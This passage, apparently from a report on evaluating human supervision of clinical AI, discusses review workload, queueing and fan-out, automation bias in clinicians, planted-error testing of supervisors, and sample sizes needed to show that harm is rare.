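When clinicians used text from a draft, they spent less time writing but more time reading, so the total time was almost the same. They discarded most of the draft's text in 302 of the 529 replies started from a draft. Clinicians may have used drafts for different kinds of message, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the drafts. The researchers excluded messages with very long reading or writing times, about 4% for each, because the clinician had probably been interrupted. This makes sense for measuring ordinary drafting, but a study of supervision should report such cases separately because handling interruptions is part of supervising.

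An earlier study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, had a control group. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds among physicians who received AI drafts first, and from 21 to 23 seconds among those who received none. The extra reading time is small, but it recurs with every message.

In the emergency departments, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in notes drafted by the AI scribe, but spent about as long editing them as they spent editing their own. This suggests that correcting a machine's draft is no quicker than correcting one's own. The scribe may still have saved time overall, because the measure left out the time spent first composing or dictating a note.

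Other studies of AI scribes have found modest time savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites research by Rotenstein and colleagues on 8,581 clinicians, which associated adopting a scribe with 13.4 fewer minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, logs showed that clinicians saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week, but most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The logs would be expected to show the larger saving, because they covered only frequent users while the survey covered everyone. Clinicians' own estimates are therefore a weak basis for staffing decisions.

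Accurate drafts do not necessarily make review quicker. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians judged 24 AI-drafted reports to be about as good as their own, but reported no overall saving in time and effort. They checked everything because they were still responsible for the result, a problem the paper calls an "accountability paradox".

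Savings may be larger when the original task is long. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) collected 96 reports from experts who used an AI agent to interpret genetic data. The experts estimated that the agent saved more than 15 minutes in 17 of 22 difficult analyses but in none of the five simple ones. These are also users' estimates, but the pattern makes sense because checking an answer can be much quicker than working it out. A prescription renewal is short, so there is less time to save.

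A tool may still be worth having if it makes the work easier but not faster. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

### Load and waiting

Once researchers know how long each case takes, they can estimate how many supervisors a service needs:

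load = arrivals per hour × minutes per case ÷ supervisor minutes available per hour

In the invented clinic, a clinician spends four minutes on each of the 15 handovers, taking over, recovering context and recording. That is 60 minutes of work an hour, which fully occupies one clinician. Reviewing the other 45 requests at one minute each brings the total to 105 minutes. Two clinicians have 120 minutes between them, so their load is 87.5%.

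A load below 100% may look comfortable, but cases don't arrive at convenient intervals. Some arrive together and have to wait, and a clinician cannot save up the idle minutes from a quiet spell to use later. The simplest model of a queue has one clinician, cases that arrive at random and tasks of varying length. It gives:

mean wait = mean task length × load ÷ (1 − load)

For a task that takes four minutes on average, the waits are:

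| Load | Mean wait before the clinician starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 75% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |

When a clinician's load rises from 50% to 90%, the clinician is less than twice as busy, but patients wait nine times as long. The length of the waits depends on the model's assumptions. If every task took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise ninefold. In the same kind of model, patients wait less than half as long when two clinicians share one queue as when each has a separate queue. Urgent cases can also go first, provided the software recognises them.

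A 36-minute wait is harmless for most renewals but would be dangerous for a patient describing chest pain. The maximum safe load therefore depends on how urgent the handovers can be, and a service that handles emergencies needs its supervisors to be idle some of the time.

Averages can also hide peaks. Suppose one clinician receives 30 handovers between 9 and 10 in the morning, then five an hour for the rest of an eight-hour shift, and each takes four minutes. The average load over the shift is only 54%, but by 10 o'clock an hour's work is waiting, and the clinician won't catch up until about 11:30. A shared fault, such as a pharmacy database outage, can cause a similar peak because the software may hand over every request at once. Studies should report the busiest 15 minutes and the longest waits as well as the daily average.

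### How many systems can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a measure for this called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it:

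fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a chatbot can safely run for four minutes between checks, and each check takes one minute, the fan-out is five. While one chatbot runs, the supervisor has time to check four others.

In *Plan or not*, the estimate was 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that couldn't. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed a way to measure it with several robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found in simulations that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and that they thought this limit depended heavily on the task. None of these figures should be used to decide how many staff a clinic needs.

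The formula's assumptions are also optimistic. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that it assumes the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence, with no false alarms. In a clinic, two patients may need help at the same moment. Switching between chats also takes time. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to reread each chat before checking it, the interaction time becomes 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.7, or three chats in practice.

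Even under ideal conditions, a supervisor working at full fan-out is always busy. In the simple queue model, the wait at 100% load grows without limit, so fan-out is an upper limit, not a staffing target. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes how an operator can use free time to manage more robots. In a clinic, it may be better to keep some of that time free for emergencies.

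Neglect time is the hardest number to estimate for a clinical system, because a chatbot giving bad advice can continue fluently, whereas a robot that needs attention often gets visibly stuck. A safe neglect time has to allow for the worst plausible error, so it might be only seconds in a conversation about suicide.

One-to-one live supervision has a neglect time of zero, so its fan-out is one. Each physician who watched AMIE's chats could supervise only one patient at a time, and even a flawless chatbot would have needed as many physicians. This arrangement can save labour only if it shortens the later appointment by more than the combined length of the chat and the debriefing. One-to-one supervision is still reasonable in a first trial, when its purpose is to protect patients.

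### Alerts that break into other work

Supervisors who do other clinical work between cases depend on alerts. Each alert takes time to handle, and returning to the interrupted work takes more. If a physician receives 12 alerts an hour, handles each in 20 seconds and needs another minute to return to the previous task, the alerts take up 16 minutes, more than a quarter of the hour. The alert system's log would include only the four minutes spent handling alerts.

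A study should measure the number of alerts per clinician per hour, the share that needed action, and how long clinicians took to resume what they were doing. Measuring the time to resume usually requires an observer. The study should also record which task each alert interrupted, because an interruption while calculating a child's drug dose is worse than one while reading email.

More selective alerts are hard to design when problems are rare. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) tried to predict when radiologists would disagree with an AI tool for chest X-rays, so that the tool could direct attention to those cases. Disagreements averaged 6.5%, and the expected reduction in the radiologists' burden was only 4.8%. The researchers concluded that the system needed fewer false positives. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays with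 65 disagreements, a predictor that found 80% of the disagreements and wrongly flagged 10% of the other X-rays would produce 52 useful alerts and about 94 false ones.

Flags do not always disrupt work. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that marks sentences an AI summary of a medical text may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians saw about 25 flags per review and took an average of 11.3 minutes with the tool and 11.4 without it. The flags appeared in a document the clinicians were already checking, so they had no other task to return to. The evidence is preliminary because the study included only three clinicians and no real patients, and *CARE* recommends that larger studies measure alert burden.

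### Mo and the 15-minute deadline

Alan, a French health insurer, has tested a form of supervision between live watching and later review. Its chatbot, Mo, answers medical questions in an app where members could already write to a doctor. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week experiment, funded by Alan, in which the service offered Mo to a random half of eligible patients.

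Mo sends its messages without waiting for approval. A general practitioner must rate each one within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The lowest rating hides the message and requires the doctor to take over. The doctor may also stop Mo at any time, and Mo does not resume. After the chat, the doctor reads the whole conversation, assesses it and writes to the patient.

Mo sent 1,265 messages, and doctors rated 45 of them (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations as good or excellent. They flagged potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but judged none dangerous overall.

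The deadline lets one doctor supervise several chats, but it is long compared with the chats. Mo usually replied within seconds and patients in about a minute. Each completed chat had roughly four messages from Mo, so many could have finished within five minutes, before the first rating was due. The doctor's check-in at the end is therefore an important safeguard, because it lets the doctor correct anything the patient has already read.

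Lizée and colleagues did not report how much time the doctors spent, and they leave the effect on workload to future studies. The design suggests that any time saved would be limited. For each completed chat, a doctor had to rate about four messages, review the conversation and write to the patient, whereas in the control group the doctor only answered the questions. Ratings may take only seconds, but the doctor has to keep interrupting other work to meet the deadline.

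Mo classified 41% of conversations as outside its scope, usually because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. Some eligible patients also declined Mo, did not reply or dropped out. At the rates in the study, Mo would have completed about 37% of all conversations even if the service had offered it to every eligible patient, so a saving of two minutes per completed chat would average about 45 seconds per conversation across the service.

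### g-AMIE and review at the physician's convenience

Physicians can review a system's work in one block if it has no deadline. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that collects the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. g-AMIE then drafts a clinical note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An overseeing physician edits these drafts and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

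In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. The overseeing physicians, who were more experienced, didn't know which of the three had conducted each interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

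Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. This is the most encouraging workload result for conversational AI so far, but the full consultations came from an earlier study with different physicians and a different selection of cases. The saving might also be smaller compared with a spoken appointment, because typing is slow. The figure also excludes follow-up. Overseers declined to send g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of cases, and if each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%.

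Overseeing g-AMIE took slightly longer than overseeing the human clinicians, probably because its notes were longer. But the human interviews had already taken a clinician's time, so g-AMIE could still require less labour overall.

The panel rated the overall quality favourably in 68% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35% for the early-career physicians and 43% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But it considered the overseers' decisions appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in another 43% it thought the overseer had not edited the patient's message properly.

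The overseeing physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in about 13 of the 60 cases and better in about four. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since a very good diagnosis has more room to get worse. The physicians were also new to the task and had little training in it. The edits had other benefits that a diagnosis score would not measure, such as removing false statements. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that time spent on review always improves safety.

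Vedadi and colleagues also gave seven of the 20 overseers a modified NASA-TLX after the study. These seven found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at the same time. Their answers relied on memory, and the researchers say future studies should measure the load with standard methods.

Some of this work looks avoidable. The overseers wanted bullet points instead of long paragraphs, and often deleted g-AMIE's justifications for its diagnoses. Shorter notes would take less time to read, but they would leave out details that an overseer might need to spot a mistake. A trial of shorter notes should therefore count the errors overseers catch as well as the minutes they save.

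## Whether supervisors notice failures in time

A supervisor with plenty of time can still miss an error, or find it only after it has harmed the patient. How well supervision protects patients depends on what share of failures the supervisor notices and how quickly. The system's accuracy doesn't determine either, and supervisors may notice a smaller share of failures, and notice them later, when the system is more accurate.

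### Why rare failures are hard to catch

In the invented clinic from the workload example, physicians review 45 recommended renewals an hour. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an error comes up about once every 22 hours, or every three shifts. People are bad at this kind of checking. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper about pilots, reports that people get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they spend on a task, and cites studies in which people could not sustain their attention efficiently for hours.

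Trust adds to the problem because each correct action gives the supervisor a reason to expect the next to be correct. A missed error can have the same effect, since a physician who skims past a wrong renewal may never hear about it and so may not realize that they reviewed it carelessly.

Taking over is also hard because someone who has only been watching needs time to recover the context. A physician who turns to a chat when an alert sounds may have to read 40 messages before saying anything useful. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that people may be unprepared when a system returns control to them, and that fatigue and competing tasks make this worse.

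### Complacency and bias

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of automation complacency generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Automation bias is broader and includes what people do with the system's output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define it as using automated cues as a substitute for looking carefully. People then make omission errors, missing a problem because the software didn't flag it, or commission errors, following wrong advice.

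A physician who approves renewals without opening the patients' records is complacent. A physician shows automation bias if they open the record, see a poor kidney result and still approve the renewal because the software recommended it. The two overlap, and according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that both involve a lack of monitoring in which attention plays a central part. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Shorter shifts might help the first physician, and forming a view before seeing the recommendation might help the second.

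Experts as well as novices can miss a system's errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions apply to a busy physician supervising reliable renewal software at the end of the day.

### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

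*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tests how people perform when an AI is right and when it is wrong. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten historical patient cases and rated their concern about an imminent emergency from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

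Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved the quality of participants' ratings by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. These percentages don't measure the share of emergencies that nurses missed. Participants largely followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, and their ratings got much worse even when the notes didn't support a wrong prediction. Showing the evidence on the same screen as a recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard.

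Morey and colleagues propose that an evaluation should, at minimum, measure people and AI together and include cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The second requirement is hard to meet in an ordinary clinical trial, because a good system will rarely do badly. The experiment tested advice rather than supervision of automated action, since the AI made predictions and the nurses rated the patients themselves.

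### Physicians given faulty advice

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

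About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians' average diagnostic score was 84.9% when all the advice was sound and 73.3% when the advice was faulty in three of the six cases, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If those three cases account for the whole difference, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on them.

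*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a similar trial with 72 physicians. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. An automated second opinion like this could help supervisors decide where to look closely. But if all the models share an error, a green light would make the supervisor less careful.

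Citations can mislead in the same way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then see an AI's answer with its sources, and then keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder.

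*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

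All four studies tested systems that advised clinicians. The clinicians had to give their own answers, and no system acted on a patient.

### Checking drafts and prescriptions

In the experiment most similar to review before release, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). One draft missed signs of a possible blood clot, and another responded to a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition, as if it were a stomach bug.

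At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. On average, they missed two-thirds of the errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35–45% sent the faulty drafts without edits, and that 90% said they trusted the AI. The study had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, so it can't show how many of these errors they would have missed anyway. This doesn't matter for residual error, because the faulty message goes out in either case.

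*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) studied the last check before a drug leaves the pharmacy. A robot counted pills into bottles, and thirty pharmacists compared photographs of the pills with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw its confidence in that verdict.

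| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | AI verdict only | AI verdict with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The "no AI" figures are the same within each pair of rows because there was no advice to be right or wrong.)

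The second row matters most for safety, but it is based on only two bottles per pharmacist. With 15 pharmacists in each group, 76.7% and 83.3% are 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, a difference far too small to show that displaying confidence protects patients. The effect of false alarms is clearer because each pharmacist saw 16 of them.

The AI in this experiment gave advice, but the "no AI" column comes close to measuring how well people supervise automated work. Pharmacists checking bottles alone missed nearly a fifth of the wrong drugs, even though about a quarter of the bottles contained the wrong drug.

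### How far the experiments carry over

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in a working service. Lester and colleagues used an AI that was 98.46% accurate, but selected cases so that it was right in only 79% of them, because otherwise the pharmacists would have seen too few errors. In the message study, 22% of the drafts were faulty. Research on automation suggests that people detect a larger share of failures when failures are frequent, so supervisors could catch a smaller share in practice. On the other hand, participants knew that no real patient was at risk and may have tried less hard.

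The results look better in a large study with a more natural error rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings, one for every ten AI errors, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The rate at which the AI misled pathologists may be higher, because they would have got some of the 120 wrong without it. They could also examine the tissue themselves, whereas a physician reviewing a renewal may see only what the software collected.

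Live supervision also differs from taking advice because the action continues if the supervisor does nothing, so a lapse of attention is enough to let an error through. A clinician who must give a diagnosis has to engage with the case at least briefly. This suggests that supervisors could do worse than the physicians in the advice studies, though none of these experiments measured how long a clinician takes to notice that a running system has gone wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations.

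### Loss of skill

A supervisor who takes over must still be able to do the task. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a study of 19 doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

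According to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the study compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched the screen less thoroughly. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since the study did not randomise the timing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study, says there is still little evidence on whether such tools improve or weaken doctors' skills over time.

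*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The colonoscopy software only gave advice, and the doctors still performed every examination. A system that does the whole task leaves its supervisor with less practice. An evaluation should therefore test supervisors' unaided performance before the system is introduced and at intervals afterwards. A clinic could also reserve some routine cases for clinicians to do without the system, which would supply some of the data.

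### Time to notice, understand and act

Supervision can prevent harm from a failure only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Both sides start when the failure begins, and the time to act runs until the patient is safe. These invented figures compare a wrong renewal with a drilling error:

| | Renewal, weekly review | Renewal, monthly review | Dental drill |
|---|---|---|---|
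| Notice | Up to 7 days | Up to 30 days | 2 seconds |
| Understand | 1 day | 1 day | 2 seconds |
| Act | 1 day | 1 day | 1 second |
| Total | Up to 9 days | Up to 32 days | 5 seconds |
| Time to harm | 14 days | 14 days | 4 seconds |

In the slow case, the software has renewed a drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the drug will build up to a harmful level in two weeks. The reviewer needs a day to get the kidney results and another to reach the patient. Weekly review is quick enough if the reviewer recognises the error.

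A monthly review comes soon enough to prevent harm only for renewals made in the previous 12 days, about 40% of the total. If reviewers check one renewal in ten, they see only 4% of renewals in time. If they then recognise only a third of the errors, as the physicians did with the drafted messages, supervision prevents little more than 1% of the harm. Quicker physicians would barely change this result, because it depends mostly on how often reviews happen and how many cases they cover.

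In the fast case, a drill has left its planned path and is 2 mm from a nerve, advancing at 0.5 mm per second. It will reach the nerve in four seconds, but the dentist needs five to stop it, so even a dentist who never looks away will be too late. Halving the drill's speed would give the dentist eight seconds, which is enough.

Shujaat describes implant robots with automatic safety stops, which can respond faster than a person. But if the robot has the wrong position for the patient's jaw, its automatic stop relies on that same position, and the screen will still show the drill on its planned path. The dentist can catch this fault before drilling by touching the tip to a known point on a tooth and checking that the screen shows it there.

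The average response time can be good even when some supervisors respond too late. If nine dentists in ten stop the drill in three seconds and the tenth takes ten seconds, the mean is 3.7 seconds. That is within the four-second limit, but the drill still reaches the nerve in one case in ten. Studies should report the share of failures that supervisors stopped in time.

### How to measure detection

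When supervisors review the AI's output before release, researchers can add test cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the supervisors stop. Unlike the interruption rate, this directly measures how often supervisors catch errors. The errors should resemble those that audits have found in the system's real work, including some visible only in the full health record. The queue should also include test cases without errors, because otherwise a supervisor who blocked everything would get a perfect score.

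Estimating the catch rate precisely requires many planted errors, but planting them too often may make supervisors unusually alert. If supervisors catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Collecting those 50 takes 10,000 reviews if one case in 200 contains a planted error, but only 1,000 if one in 20 does.

Testing live supervision requires simulated takeovers. An actor can play the patient in a chat, or a dentist can supervise a robot on a model jaw, and the system fails without warning. Researchers record when the failure starts, when the supervisor first reacts, when they can correctly say what is wrong, and when the patient would be safe. Researchers should count supervisors who never notice the failure as too late, because leaving them out makes the average response time look better the more failures people miss.

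Eye tracking can show why a supervisor missed something. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes recording pharmacists' eye movements during 200 checks, half of them with AI. If a supervisor wrongly approves a drug without looking at the patient's kidney result, the problem is monitoring. If they did look at it, they may have trusted the software too much or not known what the result meant.

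Researchers should also break down results by hour of shift. Suppose supervisors catch 45 of 50 planted errors in the first two hours and 30 of 50 in the last two. The combined rate would be 75%, but detection would have fallen from 90% to 60%, which would be a good reason to shorten shifts. Researchers should plant the errors at random times so that the difficult ones don't happen to fall at the end of the shift.

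Length of experience with the system needs the same treatment. A study could test supervisors in their first week, after a month and after six months, with new cases of similar difficulty each time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for designing such studies. Years in practice are a separate variable, because a senior physician may know more medicine and still grow complacent after six months of correct renewals.

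### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Planted cases should concern fictional patients, so that a prescription is unlikely to reach anybody if every other safeguard fails. The software should also block orders from leaving the test, and the team should test that block with a dummy order before the study begins. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated environment for testing AI that handles patient messages, and early trials should take place in one.

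Tests inside a working clinic need further rules:

- A clinician on duty holds the list of planted cases and can cancel any of them.
- Testing pauses when real patients are waiting too long.
- If a supervisor is about to phone a pharmacy or call for help over a planted case, the clinician on duty tells them at once.
- Staff remove the planted cases from clinical records and from the system's own performance figures.
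- Researchers never introduce a fault into a robot, ventilator or chatbot that is treating a real patient.

Supervisors should agree to the testing beforehand but not know when it will happen, and employers should not use individual results for discipline. An ethics committee should approve the arrangements. When a supervisor misses a planted error, a second clinician should recheck the real cases from the same part of the shift, because the supervisor may have missed real errors too.

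### When supervisors expect tests

Supervisors who know that some cases are tests may check more carefully than usual, so the study would overestimate how often they catch failures. They may also learn to recognise fictional patients, whose records tend to be tidier than real ones.

An estimate of the catch rate can be useful even if it is too high. If supervisors miss two-thirds of the errors when they expect tests, they are unlikely to do better when they don't. Researchers can also audit real cases to estimate the catch rate for real errors, then compare it with the rate for planted ones. If supervisors caught 90% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the test cases were too easy or too recognisable.

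The more ambitious reply is to make testing permanent. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener that it was a test. A clinic that did the same would no longer have to worry that supervisors behave differently during tests, because the testing would never stop. The planted cases might also make supervisors more alert. If so, a clinic that dropped the tests to save time could no longer rely on the catch rate it had measured.

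Permanent testing can itself be dangerous, because a supervisor who suspects that a real emergency is a test may respond slowly. Planted emergencies should therefore appear only in the simulator, and any test cases in the live queue should be ones that could safely wait.

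## Showing that harm is rare: outcomes, comparisons and sample size

Supervisors who catch most planted errors can probably protect patients, but a trial still has to show that few patients come to harm. Serious harm is rare in routine care, whoever provides it, so a trial of ordinary size may record none even if the risk is fairly high.

### Five safety outcomes

These outcomes run from the most direct measure of safety to the least:

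| Outcome | Example from prescription renewals | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patient harm | A patient bleeds after the software renews an anti-clotting drug they should have stopped taking | Rare, sometimes slow to appear, and may have other causes |
| Harm averted by a takeover | A physician blocks that renewal | Somebody has to judge what would have happened |
| Residual error | The renewal goes through, but the patient is lucky | Needs an audit of cases that nobody stopped |
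| Delay | A patient goes four days without tablets while a handover waits | Usual care has delays too |
| Needless care | A false alarm leads to an unnecessary blood test | Looks like sensible caution in the record |

The less direct outcomes are usually more common, so a smaller study can measure them, but estimating harm from them requires an assumption about how often they lead to it. Suppose a system makes 10 residual errors per 1,000 renewals. It causes one injury per 5,000 renewals if one error in 50 injures somebody, but one per 500 if one error in five does.

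Researchers should choose a main outcome beforehand and report all five, because a change can improve one and worsen another. For example, software that hands over every doubtful renewal will make fewer errors but keep more patients waiting.

Some trials combine several harms in a *composite outcome*. "Treatment failure", for example, might mean death, a hospital admission or symptoms that have not cleared up. This gives researchers more events to count, but most of them are usually the mildest kind. A service could prevent 20 lingering coughs and cause one extra death, and its composite score would still improve. Researchers should therefore also report each component separately.

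### Blinded adjudication

In adjudication, a panel of clinicians decides whether an event was a harm, how severe it was and whether the care caused it. Panel members should not know which group the patient was in. Two members should grade each case independently, and a third should settle disagreements. A simple severity scale has four grades: harm that passes without treatment, harm that needs treatment, harm that leads to hospital care or lasting damage, and death. The panel should rate causation separately from severity, because a patient with heart failure may end up in hospital even if the renewal was sound.

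The AMIE study shows how much work blinding takes. Brodeur and colleagues asked physicians to compare the chatbot's management plans with those of the patients' own doctors. To hide which plans were the chatbot's, they cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, used a language model to put the plans into one format, and checked 270 of the results by hand. Three physicians then rated each plan's safety on a five-point scale, from likely avoidable harm to no chance of it.

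The blinding worked only partly. The physicians guessed which plan came from AMIE in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The safety ratings for AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly. Two of AMIE's 98 plans got an unfavourable rating for safety and five got a neutral one. No patient received these plans, so they could not have led to a safety stop. Each rating was the median of three physicians' ratings, so a plan could count as safe even if one of them thought it dangerous. The worst of the three safety ratings would also be worth publishing.

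Blinded reviewers can also be misled if they see only the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) describes two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read some of the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined and treated the patients saw little or no improvement. Neither group knew which plans had AI help. The feedback may have made the plans read better without making them much better for the patient, so adjudicators should see test results and follow-up wherever possible.

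### What zero events can show

If each case independently has a probability *p* of harm, the probability that *n* cases in a row pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large samples, the first equation has a simple approximation called the *rule of three*. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

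| Cases without an event | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Zero events in 100 cases cannot exclude a true rate of 3%, because a system with that rate would still have no events in 100 cases about one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower.

A study needs about 3,000 cases without any harm to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If one harm occurs, it needs about 4,700 cases, and if two occur, about 6,300.

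Much smaller samples can be enough when the harm is common. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson also warn against concluding from a small sample that a treatment is harmless.

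The formula assumes that researchers would have found any harm that occurred. When a study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If follow-up finds only half of the harms, the upper limit on the harm rate doubles, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 cases.

The rule of three also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the study. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, the rule can be applied to subgroups too. If no harm occurred in the 250 cases in Utah's first phase, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 1.2% overall, but if only 20 of those patients took anti-clotting drugs, the limit for them would be 14%.

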